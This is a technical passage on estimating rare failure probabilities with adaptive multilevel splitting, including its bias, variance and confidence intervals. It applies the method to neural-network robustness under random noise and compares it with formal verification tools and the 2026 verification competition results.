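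Whether splitting is worth using depends on p. The number of runs needed grows with the square of ln(1/p) for the last-particle version and with 1/p for direct sampling. At p = 10⁻⁹, with 100 steps per replacement, splitting needs 4.3 million runs and direct sampling needs 100 billion. At 10⁻⁴ the numbers are close, with 850,000 runs for splitting and a million for direct sampling. At 10⁻³ splitting needs almost five times as many runs as direct sampling. Branching changes the comparison in splitting's favour, because each replacement then takes only part of one simulation.

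### Bias from adaptive levels

An adaptive algorithm sets its levels using the same particles it counts, which can bias its estimates of p. Suppose it keeps the best 100 of 1,000 particles and multiplies the running estimate by 0.1. The true probability V of exceeding the new level is only near 0.1, and the later stages estimate p/V. The final estimate averages p if 0.1/V averages 1.

With independent particles, the bias depends on where the level is. If the level is the highest discarded score, the average of 0.1/V is exactly 1. If it is the lowest surviving score, the average is 100/99, which is 1% too high. Subset simulation puts the level halfway between the two, so it overestimates the probability by about 0.5% per level, or 2.5% over five levels.

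The 2.5% bias hardly matters next to a random error of 23%. It also shrinks faster as N grows, in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N. But averaging repeated runs reduces only the random error. Averaging a thousand runs of this size would reduce that error to 0.7% and leave the bias at 2.5%.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate is unbiased for every k if resampling is exact and the level is set at the highest discarded score. Their theorem doesn't cover copies refreshed by Markov chain moves, because those copies still resemble the parents whose scores determined the level. For this case, Cérou and Guyader proved a central limit theorem, which shows that as the population grows, the estimate converges to p and its error becomes normally distributed. This result holds only in the limit,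 so it doesn't give the exact bias or error distribution for a population of 1,000. The estimator in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) falls under this second case, because it sets levels from the particles' scores and refreshes copies by Markov chain moves.

### Exact unbiasedness, ties and extinction

Branching trajectories have a stronger guarantee. The unbiasedness theorem of Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, is exact and also holds for any k, as long as the process is Markov and the algorithm handles ties, copying and extinction as follows:

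1. Remove every trajectory that does not get above the new level, even if there are more than k of them, and multiply the running estimate by the fraction that actually remains.
2. Copy a surviving trajectory up to and including its first step strictly above the level.
3. If no trajectory gets above the level, stop and record an estimate of zero.

The only requirement for the score function is that every failure must score above the final threshold (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018, *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*).

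The first rule matters because ties occur even when the score varies continuously. A trajectory may cross the level and reach its highest score in the same time step. A copy of it includes that step, so if the copy never scores higher afterwards, the two have exactly the same highest score. Bréhier and colleagues tested the effect of ties on a point that starts at 1 and moves randomly with a downward drift, estimating the probability that it reaches 1.9 before 0.1. In the harder version, this probability is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the correct algorithm gave this value with 10 to 200 particles. A variant that removed exactly one particle per round, even when others were tied with it, gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², which is 86 times too low. The simulation used a large time step to make the effect visible. Smaller steps make ties rarer and reduce the bias.

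The third rule is that runs ending in extinction, with no failing trajectory, count as zeros and stay in the average. In one two-dimensional experiment with 100 particles and a target probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, 38% of the runs ended this way. Discarding them would have overestimated the probability by about 60%.

### Correlated copies and shared ancestors

A copy that has made only a few Markov chain moves is still close to its parent, so the two tend to pass or miss the next level together. Suppose each survivor produces ten particles, and the correlation between any two of the ten passing is 0.3. The variance of the measured fraction is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent particles. If this happens at all five refilled stages in the six-level example, the population needed for a 10% error rises from 5,400 to about 17,500. This figure doesn't account for any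 correlation between stages.

Cérou and Guyader give the general formula for the variance when the population is large. It adds to the ideal variance a term for each level, which reflects how much a particle's chance of getting through the remaining levels still depends on where its parent was. These terms are never negative, and they are zero if the moves make the new particle independent of its parent. Taking more Markov chain steps therefore brings the variance closer to the ideal but requires more computation for every particle.

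The damage is hard to see from a single run. In the six-level example, about 100 particles survive each stage, but many of them share ancestors. The 1,000 particles in the last population descend from only about 30 of the original 1,000. This does no harm if the moves have erased every resemblance between relatives. Otherwise, the run has explored far fewer possibilities than its population size suggests, but the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ) is still calculated as if all 1,000 particles were independent. With branching, the copied beginning of a trajectory never changes. Bréhier and colleagues show a run in which all 20 final trajectories came from two ancestors.

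Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, estimate the variance from a single run by recording which particles share ancestors. Roughly, if the descendants of a few ancestors account for most of the estimate, another run could easily give a different result. Du and Guyader (2019), in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, proved that the method also works for a class of adaptive algorithms. Their proof doesn't cover adaptive splitting, where weights are either 0 or 1 and so violate its assumptions, but they expect the method to work there too.

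The method needs several families to compare. Olsson and Douc (2017) point out in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* that the lineages merge as the number of steps grows, which makes the variance estimate unstable. They trace only the more recent part of the tree, which restores stability but introduces a bias. *Variance estimation for Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2022) replaces the family tree with weights computed backward through the run, which takes more computation. The simple version is least reliable for splitting runs with many levels and few surviving families, where a variance estimate would be most useful.

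### Confidence intervals

In the ideal last-particle version, the logarithm of the estimate is M times a constant. A Poisson variable with a mean in the thousands is nearly normal, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the estimate p̂ divided by F to p̂ multiplied by F, where

F = exp( 1.96 √(ln(1/p̂)/N) )

For example, a run with 1,000 particles and 13,700 replacements gives an estimate of 1.11 × 10⁻⁶ and an interval from 0.88 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.40 × 10⁻⁶. For fixed levels, the quantity under the square root is the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ), using the measured fractions for the pₖ. The made-up run in the previous section, which estimated 8.09 × 10⁻⁷, then has an interval from 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.29 × 10⁻⁶, which contains the true value of 10⁻⁶.

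Computing the confidence interval on the logarithmic scale keeps it positive. With six levels and only 200 particles, the relative error is 52%, so the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors would extend below zero. Both kinds of interval rely on a normal approximation. Bréhier and colleagues warn that nobody knows how quickly this approximation becomes accurate, and that the speed may depend on p and k.

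One can also bound the chance of a large error without assuming normality, but a bound that uses only the variance is very loose. In an example from Lagnoux with p = 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 10⁸, the variance alone gives a bound of about one in a hundred on the chance that the estimate is off by more than 2%. A calculation that follows the whole branching process gives about 10⁻¹², but it assumes that every particle reaching a level has the same chance of reaching the next one, which is rarely true of real systems.

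We can estimate the error without these idealisations by running the whole algorithm R times independently, with new random numbers each time. We average the R estimates and divide their standard deviation by √R to get the standard error of the average. Suppose ten runs average 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard deviation of 0.30 × 10⁻⁶. The standard error is then 10% of the average. With ten runs, we replace 1.96 with 2.26, from Student's t distribution, so F is e^(0.226), or 1.25, and the interval is 0.76 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁶. We average the estimates rather than their logarithms because averaging logarithms gives a result that is too low.

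Repeating the run doesn't have to take more computation if each run uses fewer particles. In the ideal last-particle version, averaging ten runs with 140 particles each is about as accurate as one run with 1,400, and the ten can run at the same time on different machines. Bréhier and colleagues recommend this for their unbiased algorithm. But averaging 140 runs with ten particles each gives a relative error of 15% instead of 10%, because the approximation ln(1/p)/N is inaccurate for such small populations. Splitting the particles among many runs also works badly for biased versions. Subset simulation with 140 particles per level would overestimate by about 20% on average, even with independent particles, and no number of repeats would correct that. Du and Guyader note the same difficulty for sequential Monte Carlo in general, and also that a single run may already take a long time.

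### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

Repeating the runs shows how much the estimates vary, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share. For example, six million runs of the variant that mishandled ties gave a 95% confidence interval whose width was only about 7% of the estimate, yet the estimate was 86 times too low.

Even a correct and unbiased algorithm can give estimates that agree closely and are all too low. Suppose a system fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and can fail in two ways. The first has probability 10⁻⁷, and every run finds it. The second has probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, but it starts from states with low scores, so the algorithm usually discards them early and only one run in 200 finds it. For the estimates to average p, that run has to give about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who does ten runs has a 95% chance of never finding the second kind of failure. The ten estimates will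 then cluster around 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true probability, with a narrow confidence interval.

Repeating the estimate with the same settings is an inefficient way to discover that it has missed a path to failure. Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating it with different score functions and increasing the number of runs until the confidence intervals overlap. In the hardest case of their two-dimensional experiment, the intervals from three score functions still did not overlap after six million runs. Bréhier and colleagues also compared splitting with direct sampling on an easier version of the jittering-point problem, where p was 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 600 million direct runs were feasible. Such a comparison can catch a programming error, but it may not reveal that splitting misses a path to failure that becomes hard to find only when failures are rarer.

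## Classifiers: estimating how often a property is violated

Researchers first applied splitting to neural networks to measure how often small random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed this as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given region violates a stated property. They based their method on adaptive multilevel splitting at the suggestion of Sebastian Nowozin, who had blogged about it.

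Verification can show whether violations exist, but not whether they make up a tenth of the region or a trillionth, and for a large network the proof may need more computation than is available. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, so the manufacturer has to decide whether mistakes are rare enough to put the car on the road.

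### The score and the noise

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. For an image that the network assigns to class c, Webb and colleagues define the property function

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of ( zᵢ(x) − z_c(x) )

where x is a changed version of the image and zᵢ is the logit for class i. Suppose a handwritten 4 has a logit of 9 for "4", 5.5 for "9" and less for everything else. Then s is −3.5. If noise lowers the first logit to 7.5 and raises the second to 8, s becomes 0.5 and the network reads a 9. A violation is any input with s of zero or more, so the final level is zero and every particle that reaches it is a real failure.

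The reference distribution in their image experiments is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. The failure probability is the fraction of this set of images, by volume, that the network mislabels.

That fraction can be tiny even when an attacker could easily find an image that the classifier mislabels. For a linear classifier, an attacker can put the whole change in the direction that most affects the output, while random noise spreads over all d pixels. The noise must therefore be about √d times as large to shift the output as far, which is 28 times for a 784-pixel image.

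Each image also has its own failure probability, and averaging over images can hide the small ones. If one image in a hundred fails 10% of the time, the average is at least 10⁻³, which direct sampling can measure. Splitting is useful for estimating the failure probabilities of individual images that rarely fail.

### When the true probability may be zero

The adaptive algorithm normally stops when its level reaches the failure threshold. If the network labels every image in the region correctly, the level never reaches the threshold and keeps rising toward the highest score in the region. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, P_min. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below P_min, the final estimate would also be below P_min. The algorithm then stops and returns zero.

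One experiment used P_min = e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If the algorithm keeps a tenth of the particles at each level, it goes through 109 levels before it stops and returns an estimate of zero. That estimate is statistical evidence, but it doesn't prove that violations are impossible. A positive estimate comes with images that the classifier mislabels, which anyone can check.

The rest of the algorithm is close to the version with Markov chain moves described earlier, and keeps the best tenth of N particles at each level. The main difference is that it applies M moves to every member of the new population, whereas Guyader and colleagues moved only the replacements. Moving the survivors as well reduces the correlations that build up over many levels.

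With Webb and colleagues' usual settings of N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each refill takes ten million network evaluations. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes five refills, or 50 million evaluations. Direct sampling needs about four times as many to match the accuracy splitting has in the ideal case. For a probability of 10⁻¹², splitting needs 110 million evaluations and direct sampling needs about 10¹⁴.

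### Checks against exact verifiers and direct sampling

The first experiment used a network small enough for exact verification. The network takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Verifiers had already shown that 172 of the dataset's 500 properties can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and estimated a violation probability of zero for all 328. Direct sampling with ten billion samples per property missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. The two methods agreed where violations were common enough for direct sampling to measure.

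When Webb and colleagues kept a quarter or a half of the particles at each level, their estimates for the rarer violations were biased, although in the ideal theory keeping a larger fraction reduces the variance. Extra Markov chain moves reduced the bias. Increasing the number of particles from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference. The main source of error seems to have been how well the particles moved, which adding particles doesn't improve.

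They then tested image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. For each dataset, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and estimated failure probabilities around ten test images for many values of ε. On MNIST, the estimates were acceptably accurate with 250 moves per level and highly accurate with 1,000, while CIFAR-10 needed more moves. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with 20 minutes for five billion direct samples. The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on the 100-class version of CIFAR. Memory limited this run to 300 particles, but the estimates still matched direct sampling.

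These comparisons cover only probabilities that direct sampling can estimate. With five billion samples, the relative error is 10% for a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For smaller probabilities, the main evidence that the estimates were accurate was that they stabilized as the number of moves increased.

### Networks trained for robustness

In the last experiment, Webb and colleagues estimated failure probabilities around 50 test images while training an MNIST network to resist small changes to the input. They trained it normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 100 with a method designed by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs of that second stage. The method calculates an outer bound on every output that the changes could produce and trains the network to give the right label even in the worst case within that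 bound.

At ε = 0.1, most of the images were already safe or nearly so before robust training began. At ε = 0.2, the training made failures rarer. At ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs, while training continued. A yes-or-no certificate at ε = 0.1, the perturbation size used in training, would have missed both changes. One test image was still not robust at ε = 0.1 when training ended.

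Wong and Kolter's bound can also prove that particular images are safe. The bound is loose and misses some safe images, so the fraction it certifies is a lower limit on the fraction that are safe. Splitting gives an upper limit on that fraction, because every positive estimate comes with a counterexample. The certificates also needed far more memory than splitting. The graphics processor ran out of memory at every stage of training for ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and before epoch 32 for ε = 0.1.

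### Moving particles in thousands of dimensions

All of this depends on moving the copies away from their parents, which gets harder as the number of pixels grows. The simplest method is a random walk, which adds a small random change to every pixel and then applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

The difficulty is easiest to see with Gaussian noise. If the current pattern x has d independent standard normal values, a proposal x + σW adds about σ²d to its squared length. The density falls as e^(−|x|²/2), so the proposal nearly always lands somewhere much less probable, and the rule rejects it. For large d, the average acceptance rate is about

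2Φ(−σ√d/2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the walk accepts 84% of proposals in one dimension but only a few in a trillion in 784 dimensions, even before the algorithm checks the level.

The usual remedy is to take smaller steps. Webb and colleagues adjust each particle's step size to keep its acceptance rate near 23.4%, a target from the theory of random walks. After each round of moves, they halve the step if the rate is too low and increase it by 2% if it is too high. In the Gaussian case, this target gives a step of about 2.38/√d, or 0.085 for MNIST and 0.043 for CIFAR-10. A random walk needs roughly 1/σ² steps to cover a distance of 1 in each coordinate, which is about 140 moves for MNIST and 540 for CIFAR-10. They use uniform noise, so these numbers don't apply exactly to their experiments, but they also find that CIFAR-10 needs more moves.

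Au and Beck's subset simulation avoids the tiny steps by using component-wise moves, which accept or reject each coordinate's change using only that coordinate's density. The algorithm then combines the resulting coordinates into one candidate, runs the system once, and keeps the candidate if it is above the level. This works if the coordinates are independent under the reference distribution. With σ = 0.5, a candidate for a 784-pixel image changes about 660 pixels.

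The rescaled Gaussian move from Guyader and colleagues, (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²), also avoids the problem because it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. To use it with uniform noise, one can give each pixel a hidden Gaussian value g, set the pixel's noise to ε(2Φ(g) − 1), and apply the move to the g values.

With either of these moves, a candidate is rejected only if its score falls below the level. But the score still doesn't guide the moves. Most of a random change to a thousand pixels has nothing to do with the score, and as the level rises, more candidates fall below it.

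### A pass-or-fail test with two particles

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether the failure probability is below some acceptable limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the last-particle method into a test of this. The user chooses the limit p_c and an acceptable chance α of wrongly passing a network whose failure probability is above it. The algorithm then works as follows:

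1. Draw N noise patterns and compute their scores.
2. If the lowest score is above zero, stop and fail the network.
3. Otherwise, replace the lowest particle with a copy of another one, and apply t random moves that keep the copy above the old particle's score.
4. After m replacements without a stop, pass the network.

In the ideal case, the number of replacements needed to reach the failure region follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so rarer failures take more replacements to reach. Tit and colleagues choose m so that a network with p = p_c would have probability α of completing m replacements without reaching the failure region. With two particles and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is 46 replacements, and m = 64 keeps α to 1%. At 40 moves per replacement, the test takes at most about 2,600 network evaluations. Direct sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure to reach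 the same conclusion.

Two particles are far too few to estimate p. A typical run at p = 10⁻¹⁰ makes 46 replacements, and the formula (1 − 1/N)ᴹ then gives 2⁻⁴⁶, about 7,000 times too low. The estimate is correct on average only because a few runs give estimates far above p. The test avoids this problem by using only the number of replacements.

Its guarantee is exact only if each new particle is an independent draw from above the level. Tit and colleagues prove that, with random moves, the guarantee holds in the limit as t grows. If t is too small, the copies stay close to their parents and the scores tend to rise too slowly, which makes the test more likely to pass a network it should fail.

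They compared the test with a complete verifier from the ERAN toolkit on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft. They checked five properties per network, 225 cases in all, with p_c set to 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had certified and gave an answer in the six cases where the verifier had given none. But it also passed nine of the 112 cases that the verifier had rejected. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

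Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to p_c being too high. That would mean the violations occupy less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the input region. These networks have only five inputs, so a compact region that small would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can represent. The particles may instead have been stuck away from the violations.

On MNIST, they compared the test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that can prove robustness but leaves many cases undecided. The test used p_c = 10⁻³⁵.

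| Noise size ε | Images DeepPoly proved robust | Images that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true figure is between the two columns, so 63% of the images remain unresolved at ε = 0.1. The test took about a second per image, compared with six to nine seconds for DeepPoly.

It also ran on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, where the largest network was ResNet50. With p_c = 10⁻¹⁵, a decision on one image took 1,000 to 1,600 network calls on average. For ResNet50, 59% to 81% of the images passed, depending on ε.

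### Using the network's gradient

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train a neural network, gives the gradient of the network's score with respect to every pixel, which is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Webb and colleagues suggested using this gradient to move the particles, and Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) did so in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*.

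Sharp levels provide no gradient to follow, because a particle just above a level counts the same as one far above it. Tit and colleagues therefore replace the levels with smooth weights, which sequential Monte Carlo allows. A particle x has weight e^(−βV(x)), where V(x) is how far its score falls short of zero, with V(x) = 0 for failures. At each stage, the algorithm raises β until the effective sample size falls to a chosen fraction of N, such as 85%, then reweights, resamples and moves the particles as usual.

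The moves use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a particle like a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is U(x) = βV(x) − log π₀(x), where π₀ is the reference density, so the ball tends to roll toward likely inputs that are close to failure. The algorithm gives it a random momentum v and repeats three small updates L times:

v ← v − (h/2)∇U(x), then x ← x + hv, then v ← v − (h/2)∇U(x)

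where h is the step size. It accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(H_start − H_end)), where H = U(x) + |v|²/2 is the total energy. The updates nearly conserve energy, so a particle can travel a long way and still have a good chance of acceptance. With L = 1, this is a Langevin move, a single step along the gradient plus random noise.

The paper compares these methods with Webb and colleagues' algorithm, counting each gradient as two network calls. On the hardest MNIST problem, where the failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' algorithm needed at least 500 moves per level to approach this value and gave far lower estimates with fewer. The Hamiltonian version needed about ten. The reduction in network calls is less than fiftyfold, because each Hamiltonian move can use several gradients and the smooth version goes through more stages. Tit and colleagues give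 no single figure for the reduction, but their plots show smaller errors for the same number of calls. On a linear classifier, the advantage disappeared at p = 10⁻⁶ once every method had enough calls, but remained at 10⁻¹². Langevin moves did slightly better than Hamiltonian ones on MNIST, possibly because the automatic choice of L was poor.

The reference value for the MNIST problem came from a very large run of the Hamiltonian method, which is a weak check on its own, but the other methods moved toward the same value as the number of moves and particles increased. The plots average the logarithms of the estimates, which exaggerates underestimation when the estimates vary widely.

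Tit and colleagues then tested two networks on one ImageNet image each. The failure probability was about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for MobileNetV2 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters. On ResNet18, Webb and colleagues' algorithm gave an estimate of zero even with many particles and moves.

This makes the results of the 2021 test look less reliable. That test applied the rescaled Gaussian move 40 times per replacement. In the 2023 paper, a version of the new algorithm that applied the same kind of move up to 20 times at every stage still underestimated the hardest MNIST probability. Some images may have passed in 2021 because the particles were moving too slowly.

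Methods that need gradients can't be used on systems that don't have them, such as random forests. Gradients can also help in other ways. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to find weak regions and guide importance sampling toward them, though they acknowledge that this doesn't work for inputs as large as ImageNet's. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies gradient-guided splitting to the internal activations of language models.

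### Failures in several separate regions

Better moves don't always help if failures lie in separate regions. Noise might make a classifier label a 4 as a 9 or as a 1, and the inputs between those two regions may score too low for a particle to cross once the level has risen. All the particles can then end up in a region that scored well early on, even if another region contains most of the failures.

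*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* demonstrates this with two standard normal inputs, θ₁ and θ₂. The system fails if θ₁ exceeds 4 or θ₂ exceeds 5. The total failure probability is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, and the θ₁ side accounts for 99% of it. But the score rises earlier on the θ₂ side. A point with θ₂ = 2 already scores within 0.3 of the failure threshold, while θ₁ has to reach 3.7 to get as close. Only about one in 200 of the points that score this close is on the θ₁ side.

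With 500 particles per level, a typical run of ordinary subset simulation loses all its particles on the θ₁ side. It then finds only the failures with θ₂ above 5 and gives an estimate about 110 times too low. A few runs keep some particles on the θ₁ side and overestimate the total failure probability, so the average of 10,000 runs is still almost exactly right, at 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

The proposed remedy divides the input space into bins, each covering a range of directions from the origin, and gives each bin its own levels. The method keeps the best fifth of the particles in each bin, so particles in a slow direction are compared only with others in the same bin. It then estimates the failure probability in each bin and adds the results. With two bins that separated the two failure regions, the typical error at 500 particles fell from a factor of about 80 to a factor of about 3, with 6% more runs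 of the system. A division that put the main failure region and half of the other one in the same bin gave almost no improvement.

In a second example, with four equally important failure regions, ordinary subset simulation often missed some regions but still estimated the total failure probability reasonably well. The binned version found all four, but its errors in the total were slightly larger because it had to estimate more levels from the same number of particles.

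Both examples have only two inputs, so the obvious default of one bin for each combination of positive and negative inputs gives four bins. For an MNIST image, it would give 2⁷⁸⁴. For a classifier, it might be better to divide the particles by which wrong class has the highest logit, which gives only nine bins for ten digits. This would still miss separate regions that lead to the same wrong label. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) instead combines subset simulation with importance sampling from several proposal distributions at once, so that different proposals can concentrate on different failure regions.

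### Recent work on vision models

Splitting is one of several ways to estimate how often random noise causes a classifier to make an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists fifteen sets of work on the subject since 2019, nearly all on image classification. Four use adaptive multilevel splitting, including one that measures how often noise spoils an explanation of a classifier's decision. Several others use direct sampling with a confidence bound, which is simpler and works well when failures are not too rare. Zhao names benchmarking these methods as an open problem.

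*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of methods for training networks to fail rarely under random noise. It compares 229 models, including vision transformers and older designs, on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst changes an attack can find, reduced random failures more than methods designed for that purpose. It also lowered accuracy on unchanged images. The benchmark ranks training methods, so it doesn't show which estimator to trust.

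*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate methods can miss harmful inputs and make a network look more robust than it is. The same thing happens in splitting when the particles move too little or get trapped.

Another approach is to change the score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that places failing and normal inputs in different regions of an abstract space, then scores each input by how close it lies to the failing region. On 100 MNIST images, the reference estimate, from a million direct samples per image, was an average failure probability of 0.403%. The learned scores gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.964%. Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a badly chosen threshold, so a well-tuned standard version may be more accurate.

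The failures in this experiment were also fairly common, at 0.4%, so direct sampling needs only about 25,000 runs for a 10% error. Building the learned score requires labelled examples of failures, which are hard to obtain when failures are rare enough to need splitting. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, assuming that no level's estimate is too high on average. The bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more worrying error for safety.

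## What splitting can and cannot establish compared with formal verification

A splitting run that finds no failures returns an estimate of zero, which is evidence that failures are rare. A formal verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that no input in the region violates the property. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the property), or no answer because it ran out of time or memory. This yes-or-no verification needs no reference distribution, so a violation with probability 10⁻³⁰ prevents a proof just as one with probability 0.1 does.

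### How a verifier works

A verifier can't test every input in a region, so it computes limits, layer by layer, on what each neuron can output for any input in the region. If the limits on the final output rule out a violation, the property holds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes several versions of this method, which is called bound propagation.

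A network with one input and two neurons is enough to see how they differ. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The output is zero until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

The version that takes the least compute tracks an interval for each neuron. The first ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so f is at most 1. This bound is too loose because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

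A method called CROWN keeps track of that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines. If a ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Here, this gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

The best choice is α = 1/4, which makes the right-hand side 0.75 for every x. That is better than 1 but still above 0.6.

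The verifier now splits the problem in two, according to whether the first neuron is on or off. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and so does the network. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and the bound becomes x − 2α(x − 0.5), which is 0.5 when α = 1/2. The output is below 0.6 in both cases, so the proof is complete. If the claim had been that f never exceeds 0.4, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

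In branch-and-bound, the verifier can split either the input region or the unstable neurons, which are those whose input can be positive or negative within the region (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). It computes new bounds for each piece and keeps splitting until it has proved every piece safe or found a counterexample. A graphics processor can handle thousands of pieces at once, but k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and much of the research in this field is about choosing splits that avoid exploring most of them.

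### Why the problem is NP-hard

No known verification algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time for every network, because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the example clause, let s = a + b + (1 − c). If every input is exactly 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network's first output is the sum of these values over all the clauses.

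The second output enforces that condition by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output equal to the number of clauses and the second output equal to zero. A verifier that could always answer such questions quickly could also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

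In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the ReLUs. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many problems in practice are much easier. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them.

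### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
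|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is almost two thousand times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems let every pixel change by 1/255 of its range, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. (The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, had removed the easiest images from them, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.)

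Verifiers are far from handling current language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal methods still apply only to small networks, though it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied its method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. At one perturbation size, it certified for 40% of the samples that small changes would not alter the predicted next token. Some earlier certificates were wrong. Doubling the method's error margin removed all the known errors, but the factor of two was based on tests, so the certificates are not strict proofs.

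In practice, memory becomes a limit before the number of splits does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the network's weights over two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. They then found that the adjustable slopes (the α values in the example above) took up more memory than the weights during branch-and-bound.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produced it. The competition marks a claimed proof wrong if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and a claimed counterexample wrong if it fails a check. The winner had one wrong answer, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none.

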